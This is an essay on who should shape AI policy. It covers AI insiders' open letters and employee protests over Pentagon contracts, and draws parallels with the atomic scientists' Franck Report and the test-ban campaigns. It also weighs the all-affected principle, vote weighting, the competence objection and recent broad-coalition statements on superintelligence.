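In *Don't trust the AI bros* (2026), from the digital rights group Fight for the Future, director Evan Greer responded to a later round of warnings by the heads of AI companies. She thinks people should believe the executives when they say their technology is dangerous, but should not let them write the policy. She wants lawmakers to listen to independent experts, civil society and the communities most affected, and to avoid entrenching the largest companies. This seems a sensible way to treat testimony from insiders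 in general. A company's admission that its product is dangerous deserves more trust than its proposals for regulating it, because the company may gain from the regulation.

A statement can include outsiders and still show readers who the insiders are. The 2024 signatories listed themselves with their employers and put three outside scientists, Bengio, Hinton and Stuart Russell, under a separate heading for endorsers. Two of those signatories, Jacob Hilton and Daniel Kokotajlo, later joined other former OpenAI employees in a letter about the company's plan to loosen its nonprofit parent's control. According to Fortune, the Harvard law professor Lawrence Lessig also signed it. A good reason for leaving outsiders off a list altogether would have to be practical. For instance, employees might sign more readily among colleagues, or journalists might pay more attention to a list with no exceptions.

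### Google and OpenAI staff against military uses

Employees who sign a statement to press their own managers are in a different position from those who sign one their managers support. In February 2026, the US Defense Department wanted Anthropic to withdraw restrictions on military use of its models. Anthropic would not allow domestic mass surveillance or weapons that kill without human oversight, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to label the company a "supply chain risk". Staff at Google and OpenAI then published *We Will Not Be Divided* to ask their own leaders to refuse the same demands. It had over 450 signatures, almost 400 of them from Google, when Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic* appeared. About half of the signatories were anonymous, twice the share on *Pacing the Frontier*.

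The signatories wrote that officials were trying to make each company afraid that the other would give in, and that this "only works if none of us know where the others stand" (quoted in TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter urging limits*). In other words, they believed that the companies were in an assurance game, where each would hold firm if it was confident the other would, and that a letter could provide that confidence. At first this looked plausible. Engadget reports that Altman told his staff OpenAI would draw the same red lines as Anthropic.

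The common front did not last. OpenAI made its own deal with the Pentagon that month and says it kept full control over its safety systems. In April, more than 600 Google employees asked chief executive Sundar Pichai to refuse all classified work. Google signed a classified contract the same day, according to The Decoder's *Google signs AI deal with the Pentagon*. The contract permits "any lawful government purpose" and gives Google no right to veto what the government does. It includes a sentence stating that the AI is not intended for mass surveillance or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the Institute for Law and AI, thinks the sentence carries no legal weight.

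This is closer to a prisoner's dilemma. Anthropic refused alone and lost the work, while OpenAI, xAI and Google got contracts. Employees knew what their colleagues at rival firms thought, but the firms still acted in their own interest.

The April letter's signatories wrote that "our proximity to this technology creates a responsibility" to prevent its most dangerous uses, as Daily Sabah's *Google workers urge CEO to refuse AI use in Pentagon classified work* reports. But their main argument was that this proximity did not extend to classified work, because even Google's own representatives could not find out how the military was using the system.

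Google's staff had more success in 2018. About 4,000 of them signed a petition against Project Maven, a Pentagon contract to analyse drone footage with AI, and several resigned. Google let the contract expire. IBTimes UK's *'Incredibly Ashamed'* (2026) reports that in February 2025 the company removed a pledge not to build weapons or surveillance technology from its AI principles, which Hassabis justified by citing global competition for leadership in AI. The 2018 petition also had many more signatures, and Google had fewer rivals for the work then. It is hard to tell which of these differences mattered most.

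A commenter on Mowshowitz's post argued that employees' letters work when they put pressure on management, as when OpenAI staff demanded Altman's return in 2023. Most of those employees had threatened to leave for Microsoft. The Google letter of April 2026 also put pressure on management but failed, so the threat to leave probably made the difference. Some people at Google did eventually leave, but employees who leave one at a time are easier to replace than a whole company that threatens to walk out. *‘Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass’* (Collins, 2026) reports that a director resigned over the military contracts. The researcher Alex Turner writes in *Why I Left Google DeepMind* that he took his objections to the chief scientist, Jeff Dean, before he left.

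### The atomic scientists in 1945

The same reader compared *Pacing the Frontier* to physicists' letters against nuclear weapons, and thought that the physicists had not been a very important voice despite having built the bomb. Their case is a good test of insider testimony because the Manhattan Project, the American wartime programme to build an atomic bomb, was secret, so almost nobody outside it could object to the weapon. Wikipedia's article on the *Franck Report* quotes Glenn Seaborg, a chemist on the project, as saying that he felt obliged to speak for this reason.

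On 1 June 1945, the Interim Committee, which advised President Truman on the bomb, concluded that the United States should use it against Japan as soon as possible and without warning. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The Franck Report* (2017), the physicist Arthur Compton took the news to the Metallurgical Laboratory in Chicago, which did part of the research on the bomb. Seven scientists there formed a committee under James Franck, a Nobel laureate who had left Germany, and finished a report on 11 June.

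The *Report of the Committee on Political and Social Problems* (1945), now known as the Franck Report, argued that the United States could not keep the bomb to itself for more than a few years, because scientists elsewhere knew the basic facts. It warned that without international control, an arms race would begin as soon as the world learned that the weapon existed. It recommended demonstrating the bomb first, because a surprise attack on Japan might destroy the trust that any agreement would need. In the preamble, its signers wrote that they "do not presume to speak authoritatively" on national and international policy.

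Other insiders disagreed. The members of the Interim Committee's Scientific Panel were Compton, Enrico Fermi, Ernest Lawrence and Robert Oppenheimer, who directed the laboratory at Los Alamos. On 16 June they reported that they could propose no technical demonstration likely to end the war and saw "no acceptable alternative to direct military use" (quoted in JF Ptak Science Books, 2009). They also said they had no special competence in politics or military affairs. On 21 June the Interim Committee reconsidered the question and kept to its decision.

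Both groups knew how the bomb worked. They disagreed about Japan's willingness to surrender, the Soviet Union's likely reaction and the number of lives at stake, where their knowledge of physics was of limited use. When Compton passed on the Franck Report, he pointed out that its signatories had not considered the lives that would be lost in a longer war. But the Chicago group's forecast was good, as the Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949.

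Scientists' views also depended on where they worked. At Los Alamos the staff were racing to assemble the bombs, and few of them questioned whether to continue, according to the CERN Courier. In Chicago most of the urgent work was over, and people had time to think about what came next. Anyone who heard from only one laboratory would have been misled about what atomic scientists thought.

Compton had the Chicago staff polled in July. Daniels (1945), in *Poll Results of the Chicago Scientists*, explains how he did it. He gave the questions to eight section chiefs, who showed them to some members of their groups, and 150 of about 250 scientists voted. The options, whose wording Foreign Policy In Focus' *If They'd Listened to the Scientists* discusses, were roughly these:

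| How to use the new weapon against Japan | Votes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| In whatever way is militarily most effective | 23 | 15% |
| Military demonstration in Japan, then a new chance to surrender before full use | 69 | 46% |
| Demonstration in the United States before Japanese representatives, then a new chance to surrender before full use | 39 | 26% |
| Public demonstration, but no military use | 16 | 11% |
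| Keep it secret and do not use it in this war | 3 | 2% |

Supporters and opponents of using the bomb could both cite these results, since about 87% chose an option that allowed full military use in the end and 83% chose one that began with a demonstration. The most popular answer was also the vaguest, because a "military demonstration in Japan" could mean an explosion over an empty bay or the destruction of a naval base. Section chiefs chose whom to ask, so the 150 respondents were not a random sample. Even so, the poll shows the range of opinion in Chicago better than either the Franck Report or a petition could.

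The physicist Leo Szilard, a member of Franck's committee, also collected seventy signatures in Chicago for a petition to Truman. The signatories asked him not to use the bomb unless the United States had published its peace terms and Japan, knowing them, still refused to surrender. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, had the petition classified and made sure the president did not see it, according to WGBH.

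Neither the report nor the petition changed how the United States used the bomb. The decision largely preceded them, and historians attribute it to the wish to end the war quickly, the momentum of an expensive programme, doubts about whether a demonstration would work and, more controversially, a desire to impress the Soviet Union. The Franck Report gained influence only after the war. Officials released it in early 1946 with some passages censored, and it became the founding document of nuclear arms control after it was published that May, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Why the United States did not demonstrate the Bomb’s power* (2016).

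Today's insiders are freer than Franck was, and they work for companies rather than a government. Fujimoto and Benz (2026) emphasise in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* that private companies lead the development of AI, whereas governments led that of nuclear weapons. *Pacing the Frontier* reached the newspapers on the day it appeared, so the military could not have kept it secret. But officials can still read what its signatories write and do something else, as they could with Franck.

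### From civilian control to the test ban

Secrecy loosened after the war, and the scientists had more success. In October 1945 Congress took up the May–Johnson bill, which would have let serving military officers run atomic energy and imposed heavy penalties for breaches of secrecy. Scientists from Chicago, Oak Ridge and Los Alamos formed associations and went to Washington to lobby against it. Oppenheimer, Fermi and Lawrence initially supported the bill, so insiders were once again on both sides. In August 1946 Truman signed a rival measure, the Atomic Energy Act, which put a civilian commission in charge.

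The scientists deserve a good share of the credit for that, but they had help. Church, labour and women's organisations joined the campaign, Truman lost enthusiasm for the first bill, and Senator Brien McMahon had his own reasons to support an alternative. The scientists did not get everything they wanted. After news of a Soviet spy ring in Canada broke in February 1946, Congress wrote strict secrecy into the law and gave the military a formal advisory role. The international control that Franck's committee cared about most was never established, because the United States and the Soviet Union could not agree on inspections or on who should give up what first.

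The Pugwash conferences then brought together scientists from both sides of the Cold War. They were named after the Canadian village where 22 participants first met in 1957. One of the founders was Joseph Rotblat, who had left the Manhattan Project in 1944 when he learned that Germany was not close to a bomb. The participants mostly met in private and aimed to work out ideas that governments could use.

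The most concrete example concerned a ban on nuclear tests. Such a ban depends on detecting violations, and underground explosions are hard to tell from earthquakes. In 1962, American and Soviet scientists at a Pugwash meeting suggested sealed, automatic seismic stations that neither side could tamper with. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, accepted a few such stations in principle, but the governments never agreed on the number of inspections.

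Fujimoto and Benz would like AI researchers to do this kind of work. They describe how experts verifying a later treaty on medium-range missiles had to distinguish two Soviet missiles that looked identical from the outside, only one of which the treaty banned. The experts built a detector that told the missiles apart by the neutrons each gave off. Fujimoto and Benz say no comparable measurement exists for AI. If they are right, inventing one requires insiders' knowledge far more than signing a letter does.

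The chemist Linus Pauling instead sought as many names as possible. In January 1958 he presented the United Nations with a petition against nuclear tests signed by more than 9,000 scientists from dozens of countries. Most of them, like Pauling, had never worked on nuclear weapons. Their expertise was still relevant, because a central question was how radioactive fallout affects the human body, and biologists knew more about that than bomb designers did. In 1960 a Senate subcommittee demanded the names of the people who had helped him collect signatures, and he risked prosecution by refusing. Leading weapons scientists argued against him. Edward Teller and Lawrence had told President Eisenhower in 1957 that further tests would lead to bombs with very little fallout, and Teller later testified against the test ban in the Senate.

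The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty in August 1963. It ended their tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. It did not ban underground tests, so no one had to work out how to detect them with seismic stations, and the weapons laboratories could continue their work.

Scholars disagree about how much of this the scientists achieved. Matthew Evangelista, a political scientist, credits contacts like Pugwash with influencing Soviet policy, while the historian Lawrence Wittner emphasises the mass protests against testing. Others give more weight to the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, which frightened both governments, and to their shared wish to keep other countries from getting the bomb. These explanations are compatible, since a frightened government still needs a workable proposal and some public support. Jerome Wiesner, Kennedy's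 science adviser, had attended Pugwash meetings himself, but he reportedly gave most of the credit for moving the president to Pauling and to two campaign groups, SANE and Women Strike for Peace.

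## The claim of people who bear the risk

The members of SANE and Women Strike for Peace knew less about bombs than Edward Teller did. But they and their children breathed the fallout, and many people would think that this alone gave them a right to a hearing. Critics of AI companies often argue along the same lines:

1. The developers of frontier AI impose a serious risk on other people.
2. People have a claim to a say in any decision that imposes a serious risk on them.
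3. So the developers should not make the decisions about that risk on their own.

Steven Boykey Sidley gives a popular version of this claim in a column for Daily Maverick, a South African news site. He complains that nobody held a referendum on releasing these systems, and quotes the campaigner Tristan Harris as saying that "six people are determining the future for eight billion people without their consent".

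The claim to a say comes from the all-affected principle, which holds that everyone affected by a decision should be able to influence it (Fung and Gray 2024, *The All-Affected Principle*). The Roman emperor Justinian's law code contained the maxim "What touches all similarly must be approved by all". The political scientist Robert Dahl, who revived the idea around 1970, applied it only to governments. He thought it was very likely the best general principle of inclusion anyone would find, though he also listed its odd consequences. Many later theorists extend it to companies and charities. The argument about AI depends on this wider form because AI developers such as OpenAI are not governments.

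### Who imposes the risk

The executives who signed the 2023 statement on extinction risk from AI can hardly deny that the risk is serious, but other people can. Someone who finds extinction far-fetched may still accept that AI could put many people out of work. That risk is serious enough for the argument to apply, although it supports a say in employment policy better than a say in how fast companies automate research.

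Developers would die in a catastrophe too, so it is less obvious that they impose the risk on others, but they may gain more from taking it. Suppose that releasing a system carries a 1% chance of a disaster that would reduce each person's well-being by 1,000 units, which is an expected loss of 10. If the release also brings each employee 50 units, through their shares, and everyone else 5, employees can expect a net gain of 40 and everyone else a net loss of 5. The two groups could then disagree about whether to release the system even if they agreed completely about the danger.

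A developer may reply that the risk would exist even if it stopped, because its rivals would carry on. If ten factories each release enough poison to kill the fish in a river, the owner of any one of them can truthfully say that his poison made no difference. But together the ten factories kill the fish, and people downstream have a claim to a say in that. The developer's reply weakens complaints against a single company, but not the case for common rules.

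### Consent is too much to ask

Harris wants consent, which is a much stronger requirement than having a say. A surgeon needs the consent of her patient, who can refuse and stay as he is. When many people share a risk, requiring each person's consent would give each of them a veto. If 1,000 people each had an independent 99% chance of agreeing to something, all of them would agree about once in 23,000 attempts. Such a rule would stop frontier AI and nearly every power station. It would also stop a pause in AI development, because patients waiting for new treatments could veto the delay.

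People accept that drivers endanger pedestrians without each pedestrian's consent. The danger to each pedestrian is small, most also travel by car, and they can all campaign for lower speed limits. If *Pacing the Frontier* is right, frontier AI is different. The danger may be large, most people do not impose a comparable risk on the developers, and most of the world cannot vote for the governments that would set the limits. These people can reasonably demand influence over the rules, though they cannot each have a veto.

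Not every effect on a person gives them a claim. A new bakery can ruin the old one across the road, yet the old baker has no right to vote on whether it opens. Theorists therefore often restrict the principle to especially important interests. Survival clearly qualifies, but keeping one's trade is a harder case, because a translator who loses work to AI is in some ways like the old baker. She seems to have a stronger claim to a say in how society treats people in her position than in whether anyone may build translation software.

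Some contributors to the book that Fung and Gray introduce doubt that giving people a say is the right remedy. Anna Stilz points out that a minority, such as the Navajo in the United States, may lack the votes to defend itself. Joseph Carens, who writes on migration, thinks that what people decide matters more than who takes part. They have a point, since one vote among eight billion gives a person little protection against death, and some risks are so high that nobody should impose them even after a fair vote. But somebody still has to judge which risks are too high, and for that the principle works well as what Fung and Gray call a tripwire. When a decision harms people who had no influence over it, there is reason to investigate, even if the remedy turns out to be a right rather than a vote.

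### How many people, and how much influence

Taken strictly, the principle gives nearly everyone in the world a vote, through representatives, on nearly everything. The political theorist Robert Goodin defends this conclusion in *Enfranchising all affected interests, and its alternatives*. Giving a vote only to the people a decision actually affects is circular, because whom it affects depends on what the voters choose, and what they choose depends on who they are. If a parliament votes not to dam a river, for example, the country downstream is unaffected only because of how the vote went. To avoid this circularity, the vote has to include everyone whom any of the possible choices could affect.

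Dahl mentioned a friend in Latin America who suggested, half seriously, that his people should vote in US elections. That sounds absurd for most decisions, but everyone has a stake in a risk of human extinction. The claim to a say is reasonable in that case, although the idea of organising a world vote is still absurd.

A narrower rule would give a vote only to people who are subject to a government's laws. *Enfranchising all subjected* (2024) finds serious difficulties with this rule and concludes that it has to be supplemented by the all-affected principle. Under the narrower rule, a Kenyan would have no vote on US law on frontier models, since it does not bind her, even though she could lose her job, or in the worst case her life, because of an American model.

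Others would still include a wide range of people but vary how much influence each has. *Democracy and Proportionality* (Brighouse and Fleurbaey, 2010) proposes that people's power in any decision should be proportional to their stakes in it. Under this rule, equal votes are right only when stakes are roughly equal, and people with no stake get no vote. *The All Affected Principle, and the Weighting of Votes* (Angell and Huseby, 2020) gives an example with three voters and three proposals that is easy to apply to AI. In the table, which uses invented numbers, each proposal matters greatly to one person and slightly inconveniences the other two.

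| Proposal | Translator | Patient | Neighbour of a data centre | Equal votes | Votes weighted by stake |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining fund for translators | yes (10) | no (1) | no (1) | fails 1 to 2 | passes 10 to 2 |
| Faster approval of medical AI | no (1) | yes (10) | no (1) | fails 1 to 2 | passes 10 to 2 |
| Water limits for data centres | no (1) | no (1) | yes (10) | fails 1 to 2 | passes 10 to 2 |

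With weighted votes, everyone gains 10 once and loses 1 twice, so each person ends up 8 better off than with equal votes, where nothing passes.

Brighouse and Fleurbaey prove a general version. Let *I*ᵢ(*x*) measure how well option *x* serves person *i*'s interests, and let *f* be a function that rises more and more slowly, so that a gain counts for more when the person has little. In a choice between *x* and *y*, person *i*'s vote has the weight |*f*(*I*ᵢ(*x*)) − *f*(*I*ᵢ(*y*))|. If everyone votes for the option that serves them better, then

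votes for *x* − votes for *y* = Σ *f*(*I*ᵢ(*x*)) − Σ *f*(*I*ᵢ(*y*))

So *x* wins exactly when its total is higher. Because totals can always be ranked from highest to lowest, this also rules out a well-known paradox of equal votes, in which one majority prefers A to B, another prefers B to C, and a third prefers C to A.

The choice of *f* affects how much power the rich get. If *f* is the square root, an investor who would go from 100 to 121 has a vote of weight 11 − 10 = 1. A worker who would fall from 4 to 1 has a vote of the same weight (2 − 1 = 1), although the investor's change is seven times as large. Goodin and Ana Tanasoca, whose proposal Angell and Huseby discuss, go further to stop property from giving people more voting power. They would give everyone the same fixed amount to divide among the decisions that affect them. But someone threatened by many decisions would then have to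 spread her votes thinly. Angell and Huseby prefer to weight each decision separately. They argue that poor people's interests in, say, a site important to their way of life can outweigh a billionaire's investment, though they concede that some rich people would end up with more influence.

Few people have more money at stake in AI than the founders of the leading companies, so if this concession meant measuring stakes in dollars, it would return the decision to the people the argument was meant to restrain. Measuring lives and livelihoods would avoid this, but nobody has a good way to do it, and everyone has a reason to exaggerate. Crude versions do work, such as a parent–teacher association that admits only a school's parents and teachers. For extinction, the stakes are close to equal, so votes in proportion to them would be too. Proportional votes would differ more on jobs, where some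 people could lose their living and others would hardly notice.

### The competence objection

In a *New Yorker* cartoon, an airline passenger stands up and asks who thinks he should fly the plane. Interfluidity (2024), a blog on politics and economics, agrees that experts should decide in this case. The passengers' lives are at stake, but that doesn't qualify them to fly. By the same reasoning, people who cannot explain how a developer trains a model should not make decisions about it, even if those decisions could hurt them badly.

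Economists argue that voters have little incentive to become informed because a single vote is so unlikely to decide the outcome. If an informed vote for the right policy has a one in ten million chance of deciding it, and the right outcome is worth $1,000 to you, then studying the question is worth a hundredth of a cent. *Democracy, Participation, and Information* (Christiano 2019) reports that in surveys going back about sixty years, between 30% and 60% of people get basic questions about politics wrong.

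The philosopher Thomas Christiano has several answers. If ignorance were simply rational, affluent and educated people would be as ignorant as everyone else, and they aren't. Groups that gain the vote also tend to do better afterwards. He cites the economic historian Gavin Wright, who argues that the Voting Rights Act of 1965 greatly raised the incomes of black people in the American South, and of poor whites too. People also rely on others' knowledge all the time. Most know little about what is in their food or how their car works, but they can still eat and drive by taking cues from people who know more.

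Christiano's main proposal, in *Democracy, Public Equality and the Modern State* (2015), is a division of labour in which citizens choose the aims of society and the trade-offs between them, and experts and officials work out the means. In the cartoon's terms, the passengers pick the destination and the pilot flies. Citizens can choose the aims because nobody is a publicly recognised expert on them. Some people may judge aims better than others, but a society that disagrees about values will also disagree about who those people are. *Values only voting* (2017), a post on the Bleeding Heart Libertarians blog by Jason Brennan, a leading critic of democracy, discusses this solution and the problem it is meant to solve, which is that citizens would have to be experts in sociology, economics and political science to know the best means.

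Sidley would like to put AI to a vote but admits, "I have no idea what you would even ask on the ballot paper". A simple model gives a possible answer. Let *p* be the chance that a new system causes a catastrophe, *L* the loss if it does and *B* the benefit if it doesn't. When *p* is small, releasing the system is worthwhile roughly if *p* × *L* is less than *B*, or in other words if

*p* < *B*/*L*

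Experts estimate *p*, the probability of the loss. Citizens, or the politicians they elect, decide how large the loss would be relative to the benefit. If they think it would be 100 times as large as the benefit, the developers may go ahead only when *p* is below 1%. If they think it would be 10,000 times as large, *p* has to be below 0.01%.

Interfluidity objects that means and ends are hard to separate in practice, and this is true of AI. Experts disagree widely about *p*, so choosing which of them to believe can matter more than choosing the threshold. Engineers also build values into their tests. A test that flags more systems as dangerous will delay more harmless ones, and engineering can't determine the right balance. The division of labour is still useful, but someone has to keep checking which questions are about means and which are about ends.

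Christiano has conceded a related point to another philosopher, who criticised him in *The Division of Epistemic Labor in Democracy*. He accepts that experts must pursue the citizens' aims and that citizens must also have reasonable grounds for confidence that they do. He thinks citizens can have such grounds without becoming experts, because rival parties and rival scientists have an incentive to raise the alarm when somebody relies on bad science. This check works poorly if only the developers know what their models can do, so the best answer to the competence objection depends on the transparency that Jason Wolfe asked for.

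The objection shows that people at risk should not take over technical jobs, but not that technical experts should answer to nobody. Jonathan Bendor, a political economist interviewed in *Why the Experts Should Answer to the Amateurs* (Harrison, 2024), points out that experts are themselves amateurs at most things.

### What outsiders know

A separate argument for including outsiders is that they notice harms that developers miss. It is easy to confuse with the argument from risk because both often apply to the same people. But it also supports including an auditor who knows something useful and is in no danger, and it gives no reason to include someone in great danger who has nothing new to report. If knowledge were the only reason to include people, developers could stop listening once they had learned what they needed.

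Upreti and an Indian member of parliament argue in *Society bears AI risks. It must have a say in AI governance* that users and civil society can detect failures specific to a language, region or tradition. This is plausible, since a developer in California will not easily notice that a model gives bad advice in Odia. A case from public health shows how serious such an oversight can be. The Gates Foundation gave about $100 million to treat HIV and AIDS in Botswana, and deaths from AIDS fell significantly, but infant mortality rose and maternal mortality spiked. Fung and Gray report that some people blame the foundation's high pay, which drew doctors and nurses away from basic care. A midwife in Botswana could have noticed this shift long before the foundation's staff in Seattle did.

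A more ambitious claim is that a varied group generally beats a group of the best experts. Its usual source is a 2004 paper by Lu Hong and Scott Page, which Thompson examines in detail in *Does Diversity Trump Ability?*. Hong and Page simulated problem-solvers searching for the highest value in a ring of 2,000 positions, each with a random value. Each problem-solver was a list of three different step lengths from 1 to 20. One with the list 3, 7, 12 checks the position 3 steps ahead and moves there if the value is higher. If not, it tries 7 and then 12, and it stops when none of its steps leads to a higher value. Ten problem-solvers picked at random from the 6,840 possible lists did better together than the ten that were best on their own. Hong and Page's explanation was that the best ones are similar and get stuck in the same places.

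They also published a theorem, which Page called as certain as 1 + 1 = 2. Abigail Thompson, a mathematician, shows that the theorem needs a correction and that the corrected version establishes very little. It assumes that every problem-solver sometimes gets stuck, that some other problem-solver can always carry on from there, and that extra copies of the same one add nothing. These assumptions directly imply that all the problem-solvers together always find the best solution, and that copies of the best one, however many, do not. Suppose there are six problem-solvers, one for each face of a die, and each throw selects one. Fifty throws will almost certainly include all six, while keeping the best fifty of 10,000 throws gives fifty copies of the best problem-solver. The mixed fifty beat those copies, but an employer cannot hire fifty copies of one applicant.

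Thompson reproduced the simulation's result but found that diversity did not explain it. Hong and Page scored diversity by counting the places in which two lists differ. In Thompson's run, a random group of ten had a diversity score of 131 out of a possible 135, and the group of the best ten scored 120. If diversity were the cause, groups with the full 135 should have performed better than the random groups, but they did worse than the median of 200 random groups. Thompson attributes the result to randomness, which computer scientists have long used to improve algorithms.

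This criticism is convincing, and the model would be a poor guide to AI policy even without it. All 6,840 problem-solvers are competent at the task, so none of them corresponds to a member of the public. They also agree on which positions are higher, whereas people who argue about AI often disagree about that. *Network structure shapes the impact of diversity in collective learning* reports mixed evidence from real groups. *When Does Diversity Trump Ability (and Vice Versa) in Group Decision Making?* reviews earlier research in which ability tends to matter more for hard technical problems and diversity for estimating an unknown quantity. That suggests having specialists repair an AI model's security and a wide range of people estimate *p*. But the specific things a midwife or an Odia speaker has seen are a better reason to ask her than the diversity she adds.

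### People who want AI sooner, and people who cannot speak

Affected people don't always want caution, though appeals to them often assume they do. Fung and Gray open with a novel in which a Texan billionaire cools the planet by firing sulphur into the atmosphere. Some countries get a milder climate and others get worse storms. If the countries that are harmed have a claim to a say, so do those that benefit. A woman whose illness will kill her in five years has as strong an interest in faster medical research as anyone has in safety. A slowdown that seems prudent in London could lead to deaths in a country with few doctors, which may gain more from an AI that can diagnose diseases than a country with many.

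Companies like to mention such people, but mentioning them doesn't entitle a company to speak for them. Emma Saunders-Hastings and Rob Reich argue in the same book that philanthropy should be "done with rather than done to" its beneficiaries, even when it does them only good, because deciding for them what they need is disrespectful. The same holds for developers who promise cures. Somebody has to ask patients and poorer countries what they want, because they may want the medical uses of AI without wanting companies to automate AI research.

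Experts from many countries are a poor substitute for the people who bear the risk. Finlay (2026), in *AI Will Affect Everyone's Future. Its Governance Can't Belong to a Few*, contrasts a G7 table of heads of state and technology executives with the United Nations' new scientific panel on AI, whose 40 members come from many regions. The panel may well know more than the G7 about conditions in poorer countries. But its members are researchers, and coming from a country doesn't give a researcher the authority to accept a risk on behalf of its people.

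Future generations cannot take part in decisions about AI. They may have more at stake than everyone alive, since AI could benefit them or prevent them from existing, although philosophers dispute whether people who will never exist if things go wrong can have claims. Anyone can offer to speak for them, and they cannot object. One advocate might say that they need time for safety research, and another that they need the cures AI could bring. Fung and Gray mention a weaker form of influence, in which the law requires decision makers to review how their choices affect people's interests. This may be the best form available to future generations. Decision makers also have a reason to be especially careful with irreversible choices, such as those that risk extinction, because later generations could not correct them the way they can repeal a bad law.

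### The engineers and the dam

Suppose the engineers who run a dam find cracks and fear it may fail. Several thousand people live in the valley below. The engineers write a public warning that only engineers may sign. Have they wronged the residents?

The engineers don't seem to need the residents' signatures on their warning. The warning is valuable because people who have examined the concrete are worried. A thousand signatures from the valley would take time to collect and add no information about the concrete. The engineers owe the residents a prompt and honest warning in words they can understand. If a resident has noticed water seeping into her cellar, the engineers should include her report because it is evidence, not because she lives there.

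Then somebody has to decide what to do. The engineers can lower the reservoir, which leaves farmers without water in summer, or they can reinforce the dam at great expense, move the village, or keep watching the cracks. The residents have a strong claim to take part in this decision, and so do the farmers who want the reservoir full. The engineers can say how likely each plan is to work, but they have no special authority on how much danger is worth accepting for a harvest. If they had added to their warning that the village must therefore move, they would have been claiming that authority, and the residents could fairly complain that nobody had asked them.

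Unlike these engineers, the frontier companies are still making the dam higher. This gives the residents a better claim to a say in whether construction continues, though not a better claim to sign the warning. It also makes it harder to defend leaving the decision about construction to the builders.

*Pacing the Frontier* is mainly a warning, with a request for a way to slow AI development that leaves open whether to use it. The signatories did not wrong the rest of the world by making this request on their own. The all-affected principle therefore gives outsiders no right to sign an insiders' letter, but they can ask that it clearly separate testimony from policy proposals. The more a letter prescribes policy, the less it can rely on its authors' expertise, and the more it would gain from being signed by people who would live with that policy.

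Rules are different, because whoever sets them decides how much risk other people face. *Big Tech should not get to decide unilaterally*, an opinion piece in The Business Times by a former UNESCO official, argues that elected officials should assess the risks a society faces, and that no other sector lets companies decide for themselves whether their products are safe to release. The second claim is overstated, since American companies can sell dietary supplements without prior approval, but few people would want frontier AI to be regulated that loosely. Elected officials can give weight to the interests of their own voters, including patients and translators. They have much less reason to listen to people in other countries, who may face just as much risk. The principle requires that these people at least get a hearing before the decision and a public answer to their objections. For shared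 risks to life, it also supports an international body in which their governments have a vote.

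## What broad coalitions add to a statement and what they cost

People who are not eligible to sign an insiders' letter can publish their own, and they have published several since October 2025. The Future of Life Institute organised two. Its Statement on Superintelligence appeared on 22 October 2025 with more than 800 signatories, according to Nation Thailand's *Over 800 global tech leaders urge halt to development of superintelligent AI* (2025). *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) followed on 4 March 2026. The institute's press release for the first statement is now dated 27 March 2026, which makes that statement look like the newer of the two.

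In July, four economists recruited colleagues and AI researchers for a four-sentence text, which they launched with Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026). In September, more than 60 civil society organisations and experts called for a moratorium on frontier AI (Business and Human Rights Centre, *60+ civil society organisations and experts call for a global moratorium*). Media Rights Agenda's *MRA Joins IFEX Members, Experts in Call for Global Moratorium* (2026) reproduces their text. *Centering Human Rights in AI Governance* followed in October. Most of its signatories come from the "global majority", the regions outside Europe and North America where most people live.

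| Statement | Released | Who signed | Addressees | Request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statement on Superintelligence | 22 October 2025 | Over 800 scientists, politicians, faith leaders, artists and commentators at first | None named, but aimed at companies such as Google, OpenAI and Meta | Prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it will be safe and the public strongly supports it |
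| Pro-Human AI Declaration | 4 March 2026 | Unions, churches, parents' groups, conservative and progressive organisations, and individuals | None named, but mostly relevant to companies and lawmakers | 33 principles, from off-switches to labels on AI-generated content |
| We Must Act Now | 13 July 2026 | Over 200 economists and AI researchers, and some AI executives | Economists, policymakers and technology leaders | Study the economics of powerful AI and build institutions to steer it |
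| Call for a moratorium on frontier AI | 29 September 2026 | Over 60 civil society organisations and experts | Governments, AI companies and investors | Stop developing, selling and financing frontier AI until the world meets five conditions |
| Centering Human Rights in AI Governance | October 2026 | 84 academics, civil society organisations and technical experts | All stakeholders | Inclusive, coordinated work on transparency, oversight and accountability |

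### Thirty words and thirty-three principles

The Statement on Superintelligence is about thirty words long. Its organisers wanted conservatives to sign. CBS News' *Many big names in group of unlikely allies seeking ban* describes the inclusion of Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck as an attempt to appeal to President Trump's movement while his staff were trying to reduce limits on AI.

The signatories disagree about what they want. In comments that Hardin collects, Yoshua Bengio discusses what it would take to "safely advance toward superintelligence". The historian Yuval Noah Harari calls superintelligence completely unnecessary, and the evangelical leader Johnnie Moore calls creating it immoral. Stuart Russell thinks the proposal is "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", although the statement begins by calling for a prohibition.

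The signatories could all support the prohibition because it can be lifted. Someone who wants superintelligence eventually and someone who never wants it can agree about the next few years, and their disagreement will matter only if scientists and the public come to support building it. That seems a sensible compromise, but its drawback is that nobody had to settle how broad a "broad scientific consensus" must be, or who would measure it.

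The declaration came out of several workshops and a meeting in New Orleans. Future of Life Institute's *Keep The Future Human* (2026) dates the meeting to 26–28 January and notes that the institute wrote the preamble itself. About 90 people attended, and they learned who the other guests were only when they walked into the room, according to Institute for Family Studies' *Inside the secret meeting that led to the AI political resistance* (2026). The guests included church leaders, conservative academics and union representatives. AIChief reports that participants told the news site The Verge they had been invited by Max Tegmark, a co-founder of the institute. The coalition's breadth therefore reflected one organisation's choices about whom to include.

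One of the 33 principles repeats the demand about superintelligence almost word for word, and six more concern human control. The rest range much further, and include demands that companies not exploit children's emotional attachment to chatbots, that AI not supplant family and faith, that its benefits be shared broadly, and that some executives face criminal penalties. The endorsers include parents' groups, churches, unions and consumer advocates, but outsiders can only guess who wanted what because the list of attendees is private. The declaration contains nothing about discrimination or about the water and power that data centres use, although an environmental justice network endorsed it. Somebody may have objected to those topics, or nobody may have proposed them to a coalition that was meant to include Bannon.

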